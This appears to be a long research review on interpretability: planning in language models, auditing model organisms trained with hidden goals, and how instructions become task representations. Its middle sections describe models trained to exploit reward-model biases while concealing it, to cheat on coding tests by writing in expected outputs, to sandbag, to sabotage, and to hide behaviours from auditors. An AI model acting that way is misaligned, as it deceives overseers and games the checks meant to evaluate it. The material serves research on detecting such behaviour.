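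The "accountant" features favour "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than through a direct association with the word. When the researchers held all other features fixed, the effect on "an" became much weaker. The model is also not just treating "an accountant" as one long word, since it can choose "is" over "are" when the number that follows is 1. Some mid-sized models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

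Size clearly matters within the Qwen3 family, but size alone does not determine which models plan. Llama 3.1 70B failed the line-break test that Gemma 3 27B passed, and Maar and colleagues could shift the choice of article in all 23 of their models. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining gives models little reason to plan, because the text always supplies the correct previous word, even when the model would have written the wrong one. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from the words it actually chose. If they are right, negative results from small open models are weak evidence about frontier models, which have had much more of this reinforcement learning.

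Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Python code. They counted a case as planning only if a feature for a later token was active early and suppressing it changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later token from the output. Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solved, they classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label, in some cases because steering had turned the output into nonsense.

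In one task the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Another example is less convincing. For a formula containing $(n+2)$, the researchers trace the plan for "2" to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the prompt. The model has barely begun to combine words in its first layer, so it is hard to see how the feature could represent a decision about the formula.

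The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Sometimes it had a competing plan. On the formula task, for example, it gave the right answer once features for a minus sign were suppressed. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form, although 13 tasks is a small sample to generalise from.

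There is less evidence of planning across a whole chain of reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether activations at the start of a chain of thought predict its length, as they should if the model already had an overview of the steps. On most tasks they did not predict the length reliably. The two apparent exceptions were tasks where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which the model can observe without planning. A model could have a rough plan without knowing its length, so this is evidence only against a detailed overview. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. The models it studied also kept information about correct continuations that they did not use, much as Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available.

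### From one line to a lasting goal

Haiku's target is a single word that follows from the prompt and matters for one line, and the features involved are ordinary word features. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features also seem to represent the planned word in any context, without marking it as a target. So finding a feature for an outcome is not enough to show that the model is pursuing it.

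A goal that persists across tasks would have to shape many different outputs, in conversations that share no text. The activations at a line break are gone when the conversation ends, so the goal would have to be stored in the weights, or supplied again by instructions or notes, and become active each time. The model should also find another way to the same outcome when the first is blocked. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku instead switched to another target.

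Researchers also haven't found a general planning mechanism that could serve any goal. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the steering effect on rhymes in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed. But the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for articles and rhyming couplets in Qwen3.

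Tracing a lasting goal would also need a different starting point. In the couplet, researchers can trace back from one word, but a goal installed by training, or persistence in a long agentic task, may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing which features led to it.

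## Can a hidden goal be found inside a model?

Nobody knows for certain which lasting goals an ordinary model has, if any. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, models they train to have a known flaw. The best-studied one has a hidden goal of getting high scores from the system that rates its answers.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers train assistants partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well, including those that do so only because the reward model has a flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to exploit such flaws and not reveal that it was doing so.

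The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to satisfy some of these biases, and penalised it for mentioning the biases.

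Some biases were held out of training as a test. The model was never directly trained to add a verse about its poem, but it did so more often as its training on other biases continued. It also became more likely to satisfy new biases described only in the prompt. Memorised habits would not explain either result, so the model's behaviour already suggests a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

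Marks and colleagues then ran an auditing game, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The game was meant to compare white-box access, which includes a model's internals, with black-box access, which allows only prompting. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, because auditors vary in skill and cannot play again once they know the answer.

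AI agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

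Interpretability and the training-data search were both key to winning. However, the researchers used the same game to develop the agent and to test it, so its success rate may be too high. Searching the training data could turn up the documents about reward models, which would help an auditor guess the goal without showing how the model represents it. Other groups can now repeat such tests on an open copy of the model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They report that the copy withstands black-box attempts to expose its objective.

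### Features for the biases of reward models

The Anthropic researchers who traced circuits in Haiku also made attribution graphs for the original reward-pleasing model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text that included the fictional documents but no dialogues. In this text, one feature was active almost only where it discussed the Oxford study or its biases.

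The same feature was active in dialogues whatever the subject. When the researchers formatted each of 100 short questions and statements as a message from a human to an assistant, the feature was active on all of them. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the dialogues and on at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

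The wording was the same in both conditions, so the subject of the message cannot explain the difference. The researchers think fine-tuning tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character because this was the simplest way to make the idea available in every conversation.

They then suppressed the reward-bias features in two conversations. In one, the user asked for a one-line poem. In the other, the user asked for the top law schools, and the model added a reminder to vote or to call 911, the American emergency number.

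| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal rate | Rate with features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The graphs also show part of the path. Features for the dialogue format activate the reward-bias features. In the law school conversation, the reward-bias features combine with features for law to activate features for reporting emergencies, voting and phrases such as "by the way". In the poem, they combine with features for poetry to activate features for adding something to a finished text. The graphs therefore connect a representation to both its causes and its effects, which most studies of honesty have not done.

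In a third example, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate", a bias it had learned through direct training. The reward-bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, contributed more, and they promoted chocolate without involving reward models. Suppressing the reward-bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the researchers conclude that training had also created a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate. An auditor who finds a strange habit therefore cannot assume that it still depends on a goal.

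The researchers knew the objective before they started, which made the relevant features much easier to recognise. The transcoder's training data also included the fictional documents. If an auditor trained a transcoder without those documents, it might have no feature for the Oxford study.

### Words at the start of an answer

Gurnee and colleagues examined the same model with the J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports readings from the start of the model's answers to three kinds of prompt. Some prompts were neutral, such as "What is 17 times 23?", some touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and some asked the model about itself.

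"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, most often when the prompt touched on a bias. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and neither appeared in the reward-pleasing model with the older logit lens. The readings support the finding that the concept is active in ordinary conversations, but they did not include a test of whether the words affected the answers. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who did not know the goal would have to notice that "reward" and "bias" were the two that mattered.

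Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. MacDiarmid's team trained it first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Afterwards, it misbehaved in other ways too. Later safety training made it behave well in chats but not in all coding work.

The researchers gave four versions of this model 40 ordinary coding requests, none of which called for deception. They made each answer begin with "I" and counted how many of the top ten words in the readout related to deception. When the request was for a program to check credit card numbers, the comparison model's readout contained "code" and "request", while the others contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". The pattern held across the 40 requests.

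These words were already common after the model had learned from the documents, before it had practised cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training made them less common. The early signal could mean that the documents had already given the model a tendency to deceive, or only that the documents had taught it to associate coding assistants with deception. The J-lens readings do not distinguish between the two, so they are more useful for deciding which models to investigate than for showing what a model will do.

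### Characters learned from stories

Training can also give a model a broad disposition without a definite aim. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on incorrect advice about cars, one model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

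To find the cause, the OpenAI team ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character to get round its safeguards. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones.

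The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while tests of the model's behaviour still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. When a model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, training it on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers.

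Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, and the character's other habits come with it. Later work supports this explanation:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open-weight models with individual features. This made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.
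- A direction taken from a misaligned model might describe the result of training and not its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions.

This is good evidence that persona features affect a wide range of answers, but much weaker evidence of a goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. The misaligned models also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of a single feature. Wang and colleagues say that explaining how these features interact to produce behaviour may require work on circuits.

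### Are these models unusually easy to read?

All these models learned their flaws from training data that researchers had written or selected for the purpose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that such training can leave much clearer traces than ordinary training. They examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from documents, some were emergently misaligned, and others had a secret word or a preference for cats.

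For each one, they ran the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their activations. At position $j$ in the text, this is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $h_{j,n}$ is the residual stream in the middle layer on text $n$. They used only the first five tokens of each text. Even so, converting the difference into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it gave words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the activations while the model wrote made it produce text like its training data.

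An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results could send 50 prompts but identified the purpose for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant signal comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's. In three models trained on false facts, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in two of the three, as expected if the constant signal was making them worse. The third model had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing activity along almost any direction did some harm.

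Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. When the mix had equal amounts of unrelated text and original data, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Mixing sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well, so weaker training may explain part of the reduction. But broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A method that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail to find a goal that developed gradually in varied training.

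The objection only partly applies to the reward-pleasing model. Minder and colleagues did not test that model, but it too learned from documents on a single theme, and a concept that is active in every dialogue resembles the constant signal they describe. But the reward-bias feature was almost never active on the same questions without the dialogue format, so it was not present in all text. Suppressing the features also changed the model's behavior, which a useless residue of training could not explain. The interventions therefore remain good evidence about this model, though the objection gives reason to doubt that finding its goal shows how easily researchers could find one in a frontier model.

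Emergent misalignment also results from narrow training, and six of the 33 organisms were of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it with existing questions, and compared models before and after a short fine-tuning.

### Internal tools against plain questioning

Testing on one model is a poor basis for choosing an auditing method. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or KTO, which also penalised confessions.

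Before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
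| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The target writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The target continues many answers whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

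The three best tools were black-box tools, which do not use the model's internals. Internal tools helped only with the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and on examples of concealment. For these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on conversations and the same examples, and they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points for models trained with KTO. For the hardest targets, the models trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

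This pattern is consistent with the objection about legible traces. It may also explain why interpretability worked so well in the earlier game, since that model had learned about its objective from documents.

An agent looking for a model's hidden behaviour can miss it even when tools that examine the model's internals reveal relevant information. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, features for regulation and governance helped the agent succeed in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With assisted prefilling, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

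Honesty steering did harm by making models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Other internal tools read activations on only 50 general prompts, which may miss behaviour that depends on a particular situation. None of these tools exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Assisted user sampling exposed it because the model began writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

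The agent was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. AuditBench therefore compares complete auditing procedures, and a poor result does not show that the information is absent from a model's activations.

Whether a model conceals its goal makes a large difference to any audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

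### When a represented goal is the model's own

A model needs some representation of reward-model biases to continue a document about them, and so does a model trained to warn people about them. Finding the representation therefore does not show that the model has the goal, even if the words "reward" and "bias" appear in a readout.

The reward-pleasing model provides better evidence because its features are active when the conversation is about something else, and suppressing them reduces several unrelated behaviours. Two of these behaviours, writing a verse about a poem and reminding users to call the emergency services, have little in common except that both appear in the fictional study. If the model had learned each as a separate habit, one group of features would probably not control both.

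A simpler explanation could still be that the features prompt the model to add something from a list it has learned, whether or not it would please a reward model. To rule this out, researchers could tell the model that a particular bias has been corrected. The model should then drop the behaviour if it aims to please its grader, but carry on if it is following a list. Researchers could also describe a new bias in the prompt and suppress the features. If the model then stopped satisfying the new bias, the features would be serving a general aim. The published interventions covered only biases in the training documents.

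The persona features influence an even wider range of behaviour, but they do not specify an outcome to pursue. A model playing an evil character can recommend a bank robbery in one conversation and dangerous medicine in another without pursuing any particular result. To show that such a model has a goal, researchers would need to show that it chooses different actions in different situations because they lead to the same result, and trace those choices to a shared representation.

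A model may also behave as if it had a goal without representing that goal in terms researchers would recognise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that some detection methods may work better on models that represent themselves as deliberately underperforming, which real sandbagging models might not do. Searching their activations for words such as "secretly" could then find nothing, even though they were hiding what they could do.

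## How does an instruction become behaviour?

The instruction "Give the opposite of each word" sets the model a goal, which it applies to words the instruction does not mention. Researchers want to know where a model represents the requested task, how that representation leads to an answer, and what happens inside the model when it declines a request.

### Tasks as vectors

The first detailed results came from models that learned a task from worked examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of word pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token of these prompts. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated a task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its earlier average and measured how much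 more probable the correct answer became.

A few heads had a large effect across many tasks. The researchers added up these heads' average outputs to get a function vector for each task $t$,

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on that task. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, the set contained 10 of the 448 heads.

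Without any examples, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks. Adding the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, raised this to 57.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only questions the models could answer when given ten examples, so the vectors brought out an ability the models already had. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

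Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation that the following layers carry out. The vector's effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers. Simple addition also can't explain how the vector $v$ turns a word into its opposite. If adding $v$ turned "small" into "big", it would also have to turn "big" into "small". Adding it twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if $v$ is zero.

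Later work found limits to the method. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that function vectors tended to work only if they came from the colons that mark where an answer begins. They could not get the vectors to work on Gemma 3 without examples in the prompt. A list of function vector heads is also only one sufficient set, and other sets may work too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chose heads in GPT-J by how far their output on a task differed from their usual output. On one task, only two of its ten heads matched the original method's, yet the resulting vectors worked about as well.

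### Examples and instructions

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" should lead to the same answers as a list of countries and their capitals. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also produces the same representation. The study used about 50 simple tasks and mainly Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In place of shuffled examples, it used text with no information about the task, such as an unrelated passage or the instruction for a different task.

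The resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, with no instruction or examples in the prompt. But when Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples, the two lists shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is larger than chance would predict, but most of the heads differ.

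The researchers then mixed the two methods, choosing heads with one kind of prompt and taking their outputs from the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the unmixed ones. Vectors that combined heads chosen using instructions with outputs from examples mostly did better than the reverse, so the mechanism for following instructions seems to use heads that play a minor part in learning from examples.

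Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. Part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, but the two vectors could also carry different information. The difference in attention heads is better evidence for two mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a common representation their method cannot find.

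Training after the base model matters more for instructions than for examples. The researchers compared four stages of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with released versions from different points in its training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on model answers, and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, had little effect.

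Adding instruction-based vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy substantially in three cases. The base models could apparently do the tasks once they had the vector, but were worse than the post-trained models at producing it from an instruction.

### A representation at the end of the instruction

A function vector comes from the end of the whole prompt, after the model has processed both the instruction and the word it applies to. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked earlier, at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. These models cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at that mark cannot depend on the word that follows. If those activations carry enough information for the task, the model has prepared for the task before processing the word.

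The study used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in base, SFT and DPO versions. Two pairs of tasks used the same material with different instructions. In one pair, the model had to give either the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. In the other, it had to give an animal's typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. Four further tasks came from an existing benchmark and included counting objects and recognising sarcasm.

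The researchers ran a model on the full prompt, then on only a meaningless filler token followed by the word. In the second run, they copied the residual stream from the end of the instruction into the filler's position at one or two layers. They measured the effect with the correct answer's logit and its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth.

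Some combinations of layers worked much better than others. On the flying task, layers 3 and 7 together had the largest effect in the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models, while each had much less effect alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity. If $f$ is the effect of patching a set of layers, then

$$f(\{i,j\}) \geq f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\}).$$

They found it before and after post-training, so fine-tuning does not seem to create it. A linear probe could also identify the task from paraphrased instructions with more than 98% accuracy, in both base and post-trained models. A representation that a linear probe can read may therefore still act non-linearly.

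These results call for some caution because the effects are small. In the 1-billion-parameter SFT model, the best pair of layers raised the average reciprocal rank by only 0.05 on the flying task. On the antonym task, the best result was 0.14, from layer 3 alone. The instruction vector clearly carries information about the task, but copying one or two layers of it restored only a small part of the model's performance, and the second layer did not always help.

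Reciprocal rank can also make additive effects look like interaction. Suppose each layer alone moves the correct answer from 100th place to 10th, a gain of 0.09, and the two together move it to first, a gain of 0.99. The two increases in the answer's logit might still have just added up. The researchers report the same pattern for logits, which avoids this problem. Their statistical test is less helpful, because it covered only the ten best combinations for each task. Some of these paired a layer with itself, so a positive combined effect could not equal the sum of the two separate effects.

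### Why interaction defeats component scores

If components interact this way, testing them one at a time gives misleading scores. Suppose copying two layers has the following effects on the correct answer's logit (the numbers are invented).

| Layers copied | Increase in the logit |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 1 |
| Layer 7 | 1 |
| Both | 10 |

If a researcher copies in one layer at a time, each layer scores 1, and the scores account for only 2 of the 10 points. If the researcher instead starts with both layers in place and removes one at a time, each removal lowers the increase from 10 to 1, so each layer scores 9 and the scores add up to 18. Both measurements are correct, but we can't use either to determine how much each layer contributes, because 8 of the 10 points depend on having both.

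If $x_3$ and $x_7$ are 1 when a layer is present and 0 when it is absent, the increase is

$$x_3 + x_7 + 8\,x_3 x_7.$$

Adding a fixed contribution from each layer cannot reproduce all four rows. A search that copies in one component at a time and keeps only those with an effect above 2 would discard both layers, even though together they produce the whole result.

The backup heads in GPT-2 cause the opposite problem. Removing one head has little effect because another takes over, whereas here removing one layer has almost the full effect. Testing components in pairs would reveal both problems, but a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, one with 1,024 heads has more than half a million pairs of heads, and larger groups are even more numerous.

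### From the instruction to different pathways

To study how models use instruction vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a method that does not involve patching. For each prompt, the method treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed linear maps, much as an attribution graph does. The model's output is then a sum over paths that run from each input token through particular attention heads to the answer. There are too many paths to examine them all, so the researchers followed only the token or tokens that each head attended to most. They kept the paths that, on their own, put the correct answer among the model's top 100 tokens.

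On most of the tasks they examined closely, more of these paths started at the end of the instruction than anywhere else. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences, and the second only tells the model to print "yes" or "no". Most of the paths started at the full stop after the first sentence, where the request was already complete. The heads used there also resembled those for the task about an animal's colour.

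Paths for different instructions ran through nearly the same attention heads in the earliest layers, but through different heads in later layers. The researchers conclude that shared early circuits build the instruction vector, which then selects a task-specific circuit in the later layers.

This account is plausible, but the path analysis shows only that different instructions are associated with different heads, not that the vector selects those heads. Some of the difference could also arise because the instructions had different correct answers and the researchers chose paths by how strongly they supported those answers. A direct test would copy the antonym vector into a prompt that asks for a comparative and check whether the later heads change. Because of memory limits, the researchers ran the path analysis only on the 1-billion-parameter models.

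Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim that base models can build instruction vectors but need instruction tuning before the vectors can select circuits. The evidence for this is weaker, because patching the vectors improved the base models' answers too.

### When the model starts to carry out an instruction

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) examines at what depth a model stops relying on the words of the instruction. The paper uses pairs of prompts that differ in one keyword. For example, both prompts in a pair give the word "moonlight", but one asks for its first letter and the other for its last. The other tasks are to look up a value in a short list and to say who in a dialogue wanted to go to a certain place.

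Pola and Balasubramanian copied the activations on the keyword from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer changed to match. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the answer changed often in the early layers but almost never after a certain layer, which they call the onset of instruction following. Copying activations from a part of the prompt that was the same in both versions never changed the answer, so the copying itself did not cause the effect.

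The researchers also combined the tasks in pairs to control for task complexity. In one pair, the model had to find a value in a list and then give its first letter. The onset stayed at about the same depth, which suggests that the model takes in the instruction at a similar point however much work follows.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset but began to matter soon after. Information about the instruction had evidently moved there from the keyword. A model could move an instruction to another position before acting on it, so execution may begin later than the onset. The measured onset is therefore best read as the point after which the model no longer depends on the keyword. The method also fits a single sharp break to the data, even if the real change is gradual.

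Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show in more detail what an instruction contributes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs contained features for antonyms, for smallness and for the language of the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.

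The swap changed the operation but not the word or the language, so Haiku represents the three at least partly separately. Copying an earlier answer could not produce this result, because the prompts contained no examples and the synonym features came from a different sentence. The graphs also connect the antonym features to both the request and the answer, which function vector studies do not attempt. However, the graphs cover only one simple operation and cannot explain why attention heads fetched the instruction from its position in the prompt.

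### One mechanism or many?

These studies trace particular tasks, but a model might also have a general mechanism for following instructions, such as a signal that it is complying with whatever the user asked. Finding that an instruction changes the activations is not enough to show that such a mechanism exists. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence telling them to think step by step. A simple classifier could separate the two sets of activations, but adding any other sentence might also have made them separable.

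In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal that distinguishes cases where a model follows an instruction from cases where it fails. They gave four open models five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, and combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks. A program checked whether the model had complied. The researchers then trained probes to predict compliance from the model's activations just before it began its answer.

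The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new writing tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types of instruction, which is little or no better than guessing. Training on 25 types instead of five did not solve the problem. A probe trained on keyword rules can therefore predict whether a model will include a keyword in a CV or a joke, but it can barely predict whether the model will end with a required sentence. Heo and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no global direction for instruction following.

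Steering along the identified direction raised compliance from 57% to 59% in one model, from 58% to 64% in another, and by three and four percentage points in the other two. Random directions lowered compliance in all four models, so the gains did not come merely from disturbing the activations. But the gains were small, and further tests linked the direction more to a prompt's wording than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

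Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built a separate vector for each instruction by comparing activations with and without it (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*). Adding these vectors helped models follow rules about format, length and which words to include. Vectors from instruction-tuned models also helped base models, as they did in Davidson and colleagues' later experiments. The method does not need a general compliance signal, because each vector represents a particular request.

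*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) reports the most direct recent test for a signal shared across instructions. It compares probes trained on single tasks with a general probe trained on all nine tasks, which range from producing a sentence of a set length to writing a positive review. The three models tested had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. In the Llama model, the general probe had an average accuracy of 0.72, while the single-task probes ranged from 0.69 for keeping to a topic to 0.82 for character counts and avoiding a word. The general probe was worse than most single-task probes but better than the weakest, so this comparison alone is modest evidence against a shared signal.

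Other results point more clearly towards separate skills:

- Probes for single tasks transferred to some other tasks but not to most. In Llama, the topic probe had an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word.
- Probes for length and format became accurate in the first layers, while those for topic, tone and formality did best much later.
- Deleting the information that one task's probe used seldom harmed the probe for another task. Deleting what the general probe used had little effect on most specialists.

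Although Rocchetti and Ferrara call the deletions causal, they measured the effect on probes, not on the model's answers. The results show that the probes read different information, but not which information the model uses to comply.

The study also appears to contradict Heo and colleagues about timing. Its probes did little better than chance before the answer began and scored 0.85 to 0.95 during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor their compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance. However, they took the correct and incorrect answers in their datasets from existing collections or from language models. If the model under study did not write those answers itself, its activations beforehand could not predict which one would follow. During the answer, the probes may have detected properties of the text, such as whether it was valid JSON, even if the model was not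 checking its compliance.

Part of this dispute is easier to settle because "mechanism" can refer to different stages. Todd and colleagues found heads that carry many different tasks, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues found similar early activity for different instructions, so models may use some of the same components to collect and move instructions. The vectors differ from task to task, and many of the components that carry out the tasks apparently do too. There is much less support for a single internal signal of compliance. A monitor that relied on one would probably need training on the kinds of instruction it had to cover.

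### How a model declines

A model can recognise an instruction without following it. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas, Haiku refused. In the attribution graph, features for the danger of these chemicals contributed to general features for harmful requests, which contributed to features for refusal. Refusals for lack of knowledge start instead with features for unfamiliar names.

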